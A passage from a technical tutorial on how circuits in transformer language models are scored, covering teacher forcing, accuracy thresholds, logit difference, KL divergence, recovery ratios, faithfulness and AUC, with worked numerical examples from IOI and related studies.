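When an answer has more than one token, the evaluator must decide what input to give the model before each prediction. Suppose the task is to complete a report about an IOI sentence with "The giver is John and the receiver is Mary." When a model generates text freely, each token it produces becomes part of the input for the next. If it begins with "The giver is Mary", it will probably name John as the receiver, so the first error leads to a second. It might also word the answer differently, and then its tokens no longer line up with those of the reference answer.

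Researchers avoid both problems with teacher forcing, which supplies the correct earlier tokens whatever the model would have written. The prediction for token t of the answer is then

ŷₜ = arg maxᵥ z(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁ to yₜ₋₁ are the correct tokens before position t. A transformer can make all these predictions in one run, because each position reads only from itself and earlier positions. Every error also belongs to one position, which makes it easier to locate what a set of heads can't do.

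The disadvantage is that teacher forcing corrects earlier mistakes. If the set gets the giver wrong, the next prediction still starts from "The giver is John". The correct token may also reveal part of the remaining answer. Once the text names John as the giver, a set of heads can find the receiver by picking the name that the report hasn't used yet, without having worked out who gave what to whom. Teacher-forced accuracy therefore measures how often the set predicts the next token correctly given correct preceding tokens, not how often it would produce the whole answer.

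### Format tokens

If each word and the final full stop is one token, the report about John and Mary has ten tokens. Eight of them are the same in every answer, and only the two names depend on the prompt. A set of heads that always gets both names wrong but the other eight tokens right still has a per-token accuracy of 80%.

The eight fixed tokens are especially easy to predict under common test conditions, even without the heads in the proposed set. Mean ablation can leave the fixed wording of the answer intact, and teacher forcing then shows the model where it is in the sentence, so "receiver" is an obvious continuation of "The giver is John and the".

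The table shows what a researcher might find for two sets of heads. Set A gets neither name right, while set B always gets the giver right and gets the receiver right on half the prompts.

| Heads left running | All ten tokens | Giver | Receiver | Both name positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Set A | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Set B | 95% | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

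Across all ten tokens, set B's accuracy is only five percentage points below the full model's. The whole difference comes from the receiver token. Set B's accuracy on just the two informative positions is 75%, which better summarizes what the set contributes.

The baseline with all heads ablated is useful even when a researcher can't easily separate format from content. It allows the score to be put on a scale from the ablated model to the full one:

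rescaled accuracy = (accuracy of the set − accuracy with all heads ablated) / (accuracy of the full model − accuracy with all heads ablated)

Set A scores (80 − 80)/(100 − 80) = 0%, and set B scores (95 − 80)/(100 − 80) = 75%. Set B's score matches its accuracy on the names because the ablated model in this example gets every format token right and every name wrong. With real models the two figures will usually differ, and the rescaled score becomes unstable if the ablated and full models perform almost equally well.

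### The 400 heads of Llama-2 7B

*How to think step-by-step* (Dutta, Singh and colleagues, 2024), an early study of multi-step answers, scored only informative positions and gave the model the earlier steps. It tested Llama-2 7B, a 2023 model with 1,024 heads, on reasoning about invented categories. Given statements such as "Max is a lempus", the model had to write out its reasoning and conclude whether Max was bright. The prompt began with six worked examples that showed the format.

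The team divided each answer into ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, and treated each step as a separate prediction. In some steps the model chooses which fact to use next, in some it copies a fact from the question, and in two it combines facts into a new conclusion. The steps exclude words such as "is" and the full stops between sentences. The prompt for each step already contains the reasoning that comes before it, which has the same effect as teacher forcing.

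The researchers gave each head an importance score based on how much it helped with combining facts. They then applied mean ablation to the heads whose scores were closest to the average and kept those with unusually high or low scores, since both extremes indicated a strong effect. They reported that about 400 heads were enough to keep more than 90% of the original accuracy. The results for the individual steps are more varied:

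| Heads kept | Steps | Accuracy relative to the full model |
|---|---|---|
| 549 | 0, 5, 6 | 1.00, 0.93, 0.94 |
| 470 | 1, 4 | 0.93, 0.99 |
| 407 | 2, 3, 7, 8 | 0.96, 1.00, 0.88, 0.95 |
| 361 | 9 | 0.91 |

The average is about 458 heads, and one of the steps with 407 heads scores just under 90%. Steps 5 and 9 both combine facts, yet step 5 needed 188 more heads for a similar score. Dutta and colleagues point out that the conclusion of step 9 already appears in the question ("Max is bright"), whereas the model has to derive the conclusion of step 5. Here too, text in the prompt makes an informative token easier to predict.

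The percentages also cover only the inputs that the full model got right, so a score of 0.93 means that the reduced model was right on 93% of those inputs. The full model completed the whole chain of reasoning correctly on 35.9% of problems. The kept heads differ from step to step, so the table doesn't show that any one set of 400 heads can write a complete answer. Even if one set reached all ten accuracies and its errors were independent, it would get every step right on only about 59% of the problems that the full model solves.

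A set containing 40% of a model's heads also localizes the task only weakly. Comparing it with random sets of the same size would show how much the result depends on which heads remain. The 2026 circuits for CodeLlama-13B are much smaller, at 106 and 118 heads, but they cover only retrieving one object, not a chain of ten steps.

### What the threshold hides

Accuracy scores each prediction as either correct or incorrect. When the choice is restricted to two names, the threshold is a logit difference of zero. The table shows the result if the logit difference is the same on every prompt.

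| Logit difference | Right name's share of the two names' probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 97.1% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 100% |
| −0.1 | 47.5% | 0% |

An ablation that reduces the difference from 3.5 to 0.1 removes nearly all of the model's preference for the right name without changing its accuracy. A further reduction of 0.2, to -0.1, makes accuracy collapse. A researcher who removed heads one at a time and measured only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the last head alone was responsible for the model's performance.

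In real data the logit difference varies between prompts, which makes the change more gradual but doesn't remove the problem. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) reports a mean logit difference of 2.942 ± 1.797 and an accuracy of 94.8% for the intact GPT-2 small on 300 IOI sentences. If the ±1.797 is a standard deviation and the values are normally distributed, 94.9% of them should be above zero, which nearly matches the measured accuracy.

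On that assumption, subtracting 1 from every logit difference would lower accuracy to about 86%. Halving every logit difference would reduce the average by more, from 2.942 to 1.471, but accuracy would stay at 94.8% because no difference would change sign. Accuracy therefore depends on how an ablation changes the weakest predictions, and a large loss of confidence elsewhere may not affect it.

In a version of the *Circuit Condensation* experiment that treats each attention layer as a single component, an IOI circuit in GPT-2 had an accuracy of 0.96 but recovered only 58% of the full model's logit difference. A circuit in Llama-3.2-1B had nearly the same accuracy, 0.98, but recovered 95%.

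The study's training method removes connections in rounds and adjusts the model after each cut. Accuracy often stays level for many rounds and then drops sharply after one more cut. The logit differences may have shrunk steadily until they crossed a threshold, or the last cut may have removed something essential. Accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

For this reason, the study pairs restricted-choice accuracy with KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. It computes the divergence on next-token predictions across the whole vocabulary. For IOI in GPT-2, it compared a circuit from the further-trained model with a circuit from the original model that was equally accurate at choosing between the names. The first circuit's predictions had a divergence of 0.056 from the original model's, and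 the second's had a divergence of 0.50. The first circuit therefore matches the original model much more closely on the rest of the vocabulary. However, the comparison favours the first circuit, because the training explicitly reduced its divergence from the original model.

On subject-verb agreement, the circuits' median accuracy was 0.777, slightly above the original models' 0.764. But in the coarser version of the experiment, the circuits chose the same verb form as the original model on only 74% to 95% of prompts, a mismatch that accuracy alone doesn't show.

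### Accuracy below chance

Faumi and Sumanathilaka's main experiment shows why an accuracy far below chance needs a different explanation from one near chance. They made twelve pruned versions of GPT-2 small by permanently removing 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the neurons in the MLP layers. They chose what to remove either at random or by the size of its weights, and didn't retrain the models afterwards.

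The lowest IOI accuracy came from a version of the model that kept all 26 heads of the IOI circuit but had lost 30% of its MLP neurons, chosen by the size of their weights. Its accuracy was 17.7% and its mean logit difference was −2.475. Guessing between two names on 300 sentences would nearly always give an accuracy between 44% and 56%, so this model consistently gave the wrong name the higher logit.

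The attention weights indicate how this happened. Name mover 9.6 put 65% of its attention on "John" and only 5% on "Mary", and name mover 9.9 behaved similarly. These heads still copied the name they attended to, but it was the wrong name. Their combined direct contribution to the logit difference fell from +3.576 to −1.102.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the reversal to the loss of neurons that normally help later heads find the right name. This fits the earlier finding that the IOI circuit needs the MLP layers. The details are less certain, because they explain the reversal by the loss of the *largest* neurons, but say in their method section that they removed the ones with the smallest weights.

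By contrast, accuracy was 45.7% when the team removed the 50% of heads with the smallest weights, and 47.9% when it removed 70%. Both removals included several of the circuit's output heads. Both results are compatible with guessing, and the mean logit differences, −0.199 and −0.113, were also close to zero.

When accuracy is below chance, a higher score can mean the model is more damaged. Pruning 30%, 50% and 70% of neurons by weight size gave accuracies of 17.7%, 33.7% and 42.2% respectively, but the models became much worse at predicting text in general as more neurons were removed. The most heavily pruned model came closest to chance on IOI because it had lost most of its preference for either name, including the wrong one.

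The team argues that accuracy can't distinguish uncertainty from systematic error. This is true when accuracy is reported alone or only as a drop from 94.8%. But here the model chooses between two names, so comparing its accuracy with 50% does distinguish them. A mixed result would be harder to interpret, because a model that was confidently right on half of the prompts and confidently wrong on the other half would also score 50%.

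One model can even have higher accuracy than another but a lower graded score. The same pruned models also had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with any later year. The graded score was the average logit of all valid endings minus the average logit of all invalid ones, while accuracy depended only on the most likely ending.

| Heads removed | Average valid logit minus average invalid logit | Accuracy |
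|---|---|---|
| None | 2.855 | 94.0% |
| 50%, at random | 0.214 | 1.0% |
| 70%, smallest weights first | −0.091 | 17.7% |

When half of the model's heads were removed at random, valid endings had a higher average logit than invalid ones, but the most likely ending was almost always invalid. This can happen when one invalid ending has a much higher logit than the others. Suppose that every valid ending has a logit of 5 and every invalid ending has a logit of 4, except for one with a logit of 6. The valid endings have the higher average, but the most likely ending is invalid.

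## Graded scores: logit difference, probability and divergence from the full model

Graded scores measure how strongly a model favours an answer, so they show changes too small to alter the most likely token. Four such scores are common in research on circuits. In the table, y is the correct token and w is a chosen wrong token. For any token v, z(v) and q(v) are the ablated model's logit and probability, and p(v) is the full model's probability.

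| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Logit difference | z(y) − z(w) |
| Correct-token probability | q(y) |
| Cross-entropy loss | −ln q(y) |
| KL divergence | Σᵥ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) ) |

Logit difference, probability and loss measure success at the task, while KL divergence measures agreement with the full model. KL divergence equals the ablated model's average loss minus the full model's when both are scored on tokens sampled from the full model's predictions.

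### What each score detects and misses

A three-token vocabulary is enough to show how the scores differ. Suppose that on an IOI prompt the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 3, "John" 0 and "the" 3. Each row below changes one of these logits.

| Change | Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Loss | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 49% | 0.72 | 0 |
| "John" falls by 3 | 6 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.05 |
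| "the" rises by 2 | 3 | 12% | 2.13 | 0.44 |
| "Mary" rises by 1 | 4 | 72% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| "Mary" falls by 1 | 2 | 26% | 1.35 | 0.12 |

When the logit of "John" falls, the logit difference doubles, but the probability of "Mary" barely changes because "John" had a probability of only 2%. Probability therefore reflects little of an ablation's effect on an unlikely wrong name. When the logit of "the" rises, "the" becomes more likely than either name and the probability of "Mary" drops to 12%. The logit difference stays the same because it depends only on the logits of the two names.

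Loss depends on the same probability but uses a logarithmic scale. If the right token's probability falls from 1% to 0.01%, a drop of less than one percentage point, the loss rises by 4.6 nats. Loss becomes insensitive near certainty. *Forbidden Facts* (2023), a study of Llama-2, points out that a rise from 99% to 99.9999% takes a large change in the logits but changes the log-probability by only 0.01 nats. The study suggests using log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the right token's probability. In this example, log-odds would rise from 4.6 to 13.8. Log-odds compare the right token with all the others together, so they also reflect the rise of "the". Neither loss nor log-odds changes when probability shifts only among the wrong tokens, such as when "John" gains exactly the probability that "the" loses.

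KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary and detects all four changes. But it is 0.12 whether "Mary" rises or falls, so it can't distinguish an ablation that helps the right answer from one that harms it.

### Choosing between logit difference and probability

The logit difference between two tokens equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because softmax divides both exponentiated logits by the same total, which cancels. Anything that raises both logits equally therefore leaves the score unchanged. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that log-probability can't correct for such a change.

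They also prefer logits because the effects of patching mostly add up on that scale. Probability exaggerates some effects and hides others. Adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability from 27% to 73%, but if the probability starts at 0.2%, it rises to only 1.5%. A head could make the same contribution to the logits on two prompts but look important on only one of them when measured by probability.

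Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested whether the choice of score changes which heads a researcher finds. They changed the second "John" in IOI prompts to "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer, then restored the original output of one GPT-2 small head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads. Logit difference and KL divergence each detected both negative name movers, the heads that lower the logits of the names they attend to. Probability detected only one. The model probably already gives "Mary" very little probability on the altered prompts, so restoring a head that lowers the logit of "Mary" may barely change that probability.

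Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, partly because it can detect negative heads. The evidence from this experiment is modest. Logit difference and probability detected the same number of heads in every other class, and each detected only one of the three name movers. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts with random noise instead, probability detected both negative heads but no name movers.

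Probability is still useful alongside logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), which studies how models answer multiple-choice questions, reports both. Logits can reveal components that lower an answer's score. Probabilities allow comparisons between models whose logits have different scales, and they distinguish a change in the answer tokens' logits from a shift across the whole vocabulary.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) adds the probability difference, q(y) − q(w), for cases where other tokens absorb much of the probability. This score lies between −1 and 1. For tasks with many right answers, it becomes the total probability of the valid answers minus that of the invalid ones. In the earlier example, every valid two-digit ending has a logit of 5, one invalid ending has 6 and the other invalid endings have 4. The prompt "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" has 67 valid endings and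 33 invalid ones. Among these 100 tokens, the valid endings share 82% of the probability, so the difference is 0.64. The model would usually be right if it sampled its output, but wrong if it always picked the top token.

### The recovery score

A logit difference of 3.10 means little on its own, but a researcher can rescale it in the same way as accuracy, so that the fully ablated model scores 0 and the full model scores 1. If m_C is the circuit's score, m_M the full model's and m_∅ the score with everything ablated, the recovery is

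R = (m_C − m_∅) / (m_M − m_∅)

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses this score to compare circuits across six tasks with different measures. Its m_∅ is the model's score on the corrupted prompts, which supply all the replacement values. Hanna et al. looked for circuits that recovered at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its connections.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler calculation for the IOI circuit. The full model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 3.10, so the circuit keeps 87%. This ratio, m_C/m_M, equals R when m_∅ is zero. Zero is a reasonable guess for IOI, since the replacement values came from sentences with three unrelated names and shouldn't favour either name in the test sentence.

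To see how much the baseline matters, it helps to rewrite the formula as

1 − R = (m_M − m_C) / (m_M − m_∅)

The gap in the numerator stays the same, but it looks smaller when the ablated model scores lower. For the same circuit score of 3.10:

| Logit difference with everything ablated | Recovery |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 0 | 87% |
| −3.56 | 94% |

The last case could happen if every replacement came from a partner prompt whose answer is the other name. A recovery score is hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports the baseline.

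As with accuracy, the baseline must match the circuit test in the kinds of components it ablates. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) applies the recovery formula to MLP neurons that do arithmetic in Llama-3 models. Its circuit test ablates only neurons in the later layers and leaves every attention head and early layer running, but its baseline ablates all the heads and MLP neurons. The chosen neurons' score therefore includes whatever the heads and early layers contribute. A baseline that ablated only the late-layer neurons would separate the two contributions.

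Their underlying measure is the right token's logit divided by the highest logit. It equals 1 whenever the right token ranks first, regardless of the margin. It also changes when every logit rises by the same amount, even though the model's predictions and the logit difference stay the same. For example, logits of 4 and 5 give a ratio of 0.8, and adding 5 to each gives 0.9.

When researchers try to break or redirect a behaviour, some report the fraction lost instead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) patches activations in IOI to make the model choose the other name and measures the fractional decrease in logit difference. A value of 0% means no change, 100% means the model favours neither name, and 200% means it favours the wrong name as strongly as it originally favoured the right one.

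### Scores above 100% and below zero

A recovery score above 100% means the circuit does better than the full model on the chosen measure, but the meaning of a negative score depends on the formula. With the simple ratio, a negative score means the circuit favours the wrong answer, provided the full model gets the task right. With the normalised score, it means the circuit does worse than the ablated model. For example, if the ablated model's logit difference is −3.56, a circuit with a logit difference of −1 favours the wrong name but still has a normalised score of 36%. If the ablated model's logit difference is 1, a circuit with a logit difference of 0.5 favours the right name but scores −20%.

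A score near 100% is also weak evidence that the researcher has found the right heads. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler 13-head version that left out the backup and negative name movers and some of the heads that detect the repeated name. The simpler circuit's average logit difference was within about 0.1 of the full model's, while the larger circuit's was 0.46 away. By this score alone, the 13-head circuit describes GPT-2 small better, even though it omits heads that they had found to affect the output.

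### Averaging over prompts

To average recovery over several prompts, researchers can either average the logit differences and then take the ratio, or take a ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. The example below uses the simple ratio.

| Prompt | Full model | Circuit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 80% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 300% |
| Average | 2.75 | 2.75 | 190% |

The ratio of the averages is 2.75/2.75 = 100%, while the average of the ratios is 190%. The ratio of the averages weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so prompt 1 counts ten times as much as prompt 2. The average of the ratios weights the prompts equally, so a prompt where the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the result. The circuit's logit difference is off by 1 on both prompts, which neither average shows.

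Miller and colleagues found the same effect in the IOI circuit. Wang's team had averaged the logit differences across prompts before calculating a percentage. Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged them, which gave a substantially higher result.

Results varied widely between prompts. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, reached 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Very small denominators can produce such scores. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1.01, the ratio is 10,100%, although the gap is the same as on the two prompts above. Small denominators should be fairly common on IOI. If the logit differences that Faumi and Sumanathilaka measured in GPT-2 small are normally distributed, about 1% of them lie within 0.1 of zero.

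Ratios also mislead when the full model is wrong. If its logit difference is −0.5 and the circuit's is −1, the ratio is 200%, which looks like an improvement even though the circuit favours the wrong name more strongly.

The extreme percentages are thus partly a product of the formula, but the formula does not explain the spread in the middle half of the prompts as easily. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. They argue that a good circuit's scores should vary little between prompts, because otherwise very high and very low scores may cancel out in the average. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

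The average absolute gap is a simple measure to add. It averages the absolute difference on each prompt, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. In the two-prompt example it is 1, whereas the gap between the averages is 0. It also avoids dividing by small numbers.

### The in-context learning circuit

Gao and Gao applied graded scores to a much larger set of heads in Qwen3-4B, a model with 1,152 heads. Each prompt contains labelled example sentences and a new one to label, and the score is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong label. The labels are either "foo" and "bar" or the rarer strings "zorp" and "quil".

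The keep-only test replaces heads only at the last position, where the model gives its answer. Everything at earlier positions runs normally, including the heads that attach each example's class to its label. The test therefore measures only whether the chosen heads can read out information that has already been stored.

Gao and Gao report each result as a change from the intact model. Adding the changes to the intact margins gives these approximate values, with replacement outputs taken from other prompts that use the same labels:

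| Heads kept at the last position | Margin, "foo"/"bar" | Margin, "zorp"/"quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 79 heads | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| 189 heads | 1.44 | 2.40 |

The 79 heads reportedly keep about 60% of the margin on both kinds of label, but the exact share depends on the formula. The simple ratio gives 49% for "foo" and "bar" and 59% for "zorp" and "quil", while normalised recovery gives 59% and 51%. The estimate is also imprecise. For "foo" and "bar", the 95% confidence interval for the loss runs from 0.09 to 0.50 nats, which corresponds to a simple ratio between 9% and 84% if the intact margin is held at 0.55.

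The larger set adds 110 heads that Gao and Gao identified using meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food", as labels. With the original labels, the 189 heads raised the margin above the intact model's by 0.89 nats for "foo" and "bar" and by 1.26 for "zorp" and "quil". Normalised recovery is about 230% in both cases. The corresponding sets in two other models also raised the margins above those of the intact models, by 0.87 and 1.01 nats in SmolLM3-3B and by 0.03 and 0.75 in Llama-3.2-3B.

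### Whether beating the full model is a good sign

A larger margin than the intact model's supports the claim that the 189 heads are sufficient to read out the right label. Gao and Gao make the stronger claim that the circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates.

However, the excess is an error when compared with the model's own output. The 79-head set matches the intact margin more closely than the 189-head set on both kinds of label. For "foo" and "bar", the smaller set is 0.28 nats below the intact margin and the larger set is 0.89 nats above it. For "zorp" and "quil", the errors are 0.47 and 1.26 nats, respectively.

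Gao and Gao use the term "brakes" for late heads that reduce the margin, and they attribute the overshoot to brakes outside the circuit. The circuit includes 24 brakes, and knocking those out of the intact model raises its average margin by 1.39 nats, nearly tripling it. Brakes lower the logit of the most recent label, which counters a tendency in other heads to copy that label. Reordering the examples leaves the average margin unchanged but changes the margin on individual prompts, by more than a nat for half of them. A score that rewards a high average margin will therefore favour circuits without brakes, even though brakes make the model less dependent on the order of its examples.

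Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers in the IOI circuit guard against overconfidence. If so, these heads raise a similar issue. Suppose a model chooses between two names and is right on 90% of prompts, always with the same confidence. The table shows how that confidence affects the two scores.

| Logit difference in favour of the chosen name | Average logit difference in favour of the right name | Average loss |
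|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1.8 | 0.33 |
| 5.0 | 4.0 | 0.51 |

If ablating the negative heads raised the model's confidence from 2.2 to 5, the average logit difference would more than double, but the loss would increase. The model would still choose the same names, so the larger logit difference would come from overconfidence.

The way researchers select a circuit can also produce scores above 100%. Hanna and colleagues ranked connections by the absolute size of their effects. They note that choosing the connections with the most positive effects would give a circuit that performs better but omits connections that matter because they lower performance. If the score is meant to measure agreement with the full model, a recovery of 130% should therefore count as an error as large as a recovery of 70%.

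Another option is to select the circuit by KL divergence, which penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence. In Hanna and colleagues' IOI experiments, two fast approximate methods that used logit difference to choose connections produced circuits whose recovery levelled off at about 0.6, while direct patching of each connection quickly reached more than 0.8. When their own approximate method used KL divergence to choose connections, it no longer lagged behind direct patching, even though the test still measured logit difference.

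KL divergence doesn't work with every search method. The simplest approximation estimates each connection's importance from the gradient of the score in the unaltered model. The divergence there is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and every connection appears unimportant. Hanna and colleagues' method avoids this by averaging gradients over several blends of the clean and corrupted prompts.

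### Soft and hard faithfulness

Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, pair a graded score with a test of whether the circuit makes the same prediction as the model:

soft faithfulness = m_C / m_M

hard faithfulness = 1 if the circuit and the full model have the same most likely token at the last position, and 0 otherwise

Soft faithfulness is the simple ratio used for IOI. Averaging hard faithfulness over prompts gives the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model have the same top token. The two scores can differ sharply. If "the" overtakes both names to become the circuit's top token but the gap between the names is unchanged, soft faithfulness stays at 1 while hard faithfulness drops to 0. If the circuit doubles the logit difference but keeps the same top token, soft faithfulness is 2 and hard faithfulness is 1. Hard faithfulness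 has the same threshold problem as accuracy.

Haklay and colleagues consider the hard score more closely tied to behaviour and use it for their main results. They compared circuits that can include a connection at only some token positions with circuits that must include it at all positions or none. They tested both kinds on three tasks (IOI, choosing a later year, and gender bias), using 500 prompts to find each circuit and another 500 to test it. On the hard score, the position-specific circuits reached high agreement with far fewer connections.

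Hard faithfulness measures different things depending on which prompts the researchers keep. For IOI and the year task, Haklay and colleagues used only prompts that the full model answered correctly. Each IOI prompt has one right name, so agreement with the model on these prompts is the same as top-1 accuracy. For the gender-bias task, they kept only prompts on which the model's bias led it to the wrong answer, so a high score means the circuit reproduces the model's mistakes.

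Hard faithfulness is stricter on the year task because the task has many right answers. If the full model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with "48" and the circuit gives "55", both are correct but hard faithfulness is 0. Soft faithfulness here compares the total probabilities of valid and invalid years, so it could still be 1.

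## Ranking scores that separate right from wrong outputs

A ranking score depends only on the order of a model's outputs. Unlike a graded score, it ignores how large they are, and it doesn't need a fixed threshold the way accuracy does. The most common ranking score is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Radar engineers developed the curve during the Second World War to assess how well a receiver detected enemy objects.

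### The ROC curve and AUC

Suppose that every item has a score and belongs to one of two classes, positive or negative. A threshold turns the scores into predictions by treating every item above it as positive. Each threshold gives two rates:

true positive rate = share of the positives that score above the threshold

false positive rate = share of the negatives that score above the threshold

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold falls from above the highest score to below the lowest. With n₊ positives, n₋ negatives and no tied scores, the curve moves up by 1/n₊ each time the threshold passes a positive and right by 1/n₋ each time it passes a negative.

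Each move to the right adds a column to the area under the curve. The column's height is the share of positives that score above that negative, so the total area is the share of all positive–negative pairs in the right order:

AUC = (1/(n₊n₋)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ ( 1[sᵢ > sⱼ] + ½ · 1[sᵢ = sⱼ] )

where i runs over the positives, j over the negatives, and s is an item's score. AUC is therefore the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random scores or a score that never varies. A value below 0.5 means the order is mostly reversed, so flipping the sign of every score would turn an AUC of 0.2 into 0.8.

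AUC measures whether correct answers get higher scores than incorrect ones, so it depends only on the order of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUC for this reason. The paper compares a model's stated confidence with the agreement among its sampled answers, and neither is a reliable probability. AUC doesn't measure calibration, which requires answers given with 80% confidence to be right 80% of the time.

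When researchers test a circuit with AUC, the items ranked can be whole examples from two classes, each with one output score, or candidate tokens, each with its own logit. They also use AUC to check how well lists of heads match a known circuit.

### Ranking examples by one output score

Suppose a model must choose between "is" and "are". Each sentence's score is the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are", and sentences with a singular subject are the positives. The table shows six sentences before and after an ablation that adds 1.65 to every score.

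| | Intact model | Ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Singular subjects | 0.45, 0.25, 0.05 | 2.1, 1.9, 1.7 |
| Plural subjects | −0.05, −0.15, −0.45 | 1.6, 1.5, 1.2 |
| AUC | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy with a threshold of zero | 100% | 50% |

All nine pairs stay in the right order, so AUC remains 1.0. But a score above zero means the model prefers "is", so the ablated model chooses "is" for all six sentences and gets half wrong. Under the stricter rule that requires the right verb for both the singular and plural versions of a sentence, its accuracy would be 0%.

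Ablation can easily cause such a shift. If a head adds the same amount to the score on every prompt, setting its output to zero lowers every score by that amount. The AUC stays the same, which is useful for testing whether the remaining heads still distinguish singular from plural. A threshold between 1.6 and 1.7 would separate the six sentences perfectly, but the model's preference between the two verbs always switches at zero. A high AUC after ablation therefore shows that the output still distinguishes singular from plural, but not that the model would prefer the correct verb.

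Accuracy at the model's own threshold helps to distinguish the two. If AUC is high and accuracy is near chance, the ablation has probably biased the model towards one answer. If both are near chance, the output has lost most of the information. Like accuracy, AUC doesn't show a loss of confidence. Dividing all six of the intact model's scores by 100 would leave the AUC at 1.0.

### Ranking correct against incorrect tokens

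AUC can also measure whether correct tokens have higher logits than incorrect ones. Here are two prompts with one candidate of each kind:

| Prompt | Logit of the correct token | Logit of the wrong token |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 |

The correct token scores higher than the wrong one on both prompts, so the model's accuracy is 100%. Pooling the tokens across prompts gives four pairs of one correct and one wrong token. Three are in the right order (5 and 4, 5 and 1, 2 and 1), but B's correct token scores below A's wrong one (2 and 4), so the pooled AUC is 0.75.

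The model never compares a token from prompt A with one from prompt B, because softmax is applied to each prompt separately. Subtracting 3 from both of A's logits would leave every prediction the same, yet the pooled AUC would rise to 1.0. Pooled AUC therefore depends on differences in overall logit level between prompts, which the logit difference cancels out. Cross-prompt pairs also make up most of the comparisons in large datasets. With 300 prompts and two candidates each, only 300 of the 90,000 pairs come from the same prompt.

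Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula for the two parts of a pooled score:

AUC_pooled = λ · AUC_within + (1 − λ) · AUC_between

where λ is the share of pairs that come from the same problem. In the example, λ is 0.5, the AUC within prompts is 1.0 and the AUC between them is 0.5, which gives 0.75.

Pooling questions can also give a high AUC to a score that doesn't separate right from wrong answers to the same question. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. Nine answers to the first question are correct, and all ten get a confidence score of 1. Only one answer to the second question is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. The pooled AUC is 0.9 because the score separates the easier question from the harder one, but the AUC for each question is 0.5 because all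 ten of its answers get the same score.

The same problem occurs with real data. Bulut examined claims that a language model's internal activations reveal, within the first few tokens of its reasoning, whether it will solve a problem. A close reconstruction of one such predictor had a pooled AUC of 0.849 after four tokens, but 0.496 when only attempts at the same problem were compared. A measure of problem difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached 0.873 on 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek-R1. Zhou and colleagues tested four measures of confidence on five models. On every model, each measure was better at identifying the questions the model tends to get right than its right answers to a given question.

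Testing a claim that some heads select the right token requires a within-prompt AUC, because the claim compares candidates within the same prompt. Researchers should state which kind of AUC they report and how they average it. Weighting every prompt equally can give a different result from weighting every pair equally when prompts have different numbers of candidates.

Within-prompt AUC equals restricted-choice accuracy when each prompt has one correct and one wrong token. With more candidates, AUC can be high even when the correct token isn't ranked first. If the correct token ranks second out of 20, it scores higher than 18 of the 19 wrong tokens, so that prompt's AUC is 0.95 and its accuracy is 0%. In a vocabulary of 50,000, a correct token with 500 wrong tokens above it still has an AUC of 0.99.

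The problem remains when there are several right answers. In the earlier example of a war that began in 1732, one invalid ending ranks above all the valid ones, and the other 32 invalid endings rank below them. The AUC is 32/33, or 0.97, even though the most likely ending is wrong.

### Rare positives and precision-recall curves

When positives are rare, a low false positive rate can still mean a large number of false positives. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of positives and 5% of negatives. Precision, the share of items above the threshold that are truly positive, depends on how many negatives there are:

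| Positives | Negatives | Positives above threshold | Negatives above threshold | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 90 | 5 | 95% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 90 | 500 | 15% |

Both cases give the same point on the ROC curve. A precision-recall curve distinguishes them because it plots precision against recall (another name for the true positive rate). Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue that ROC plots can be misleading about reliability when negatives greatly outnumber positives. Next-token prediction is an extreme case, since there may be about 50,000 incorrect tokens for a single correct one.

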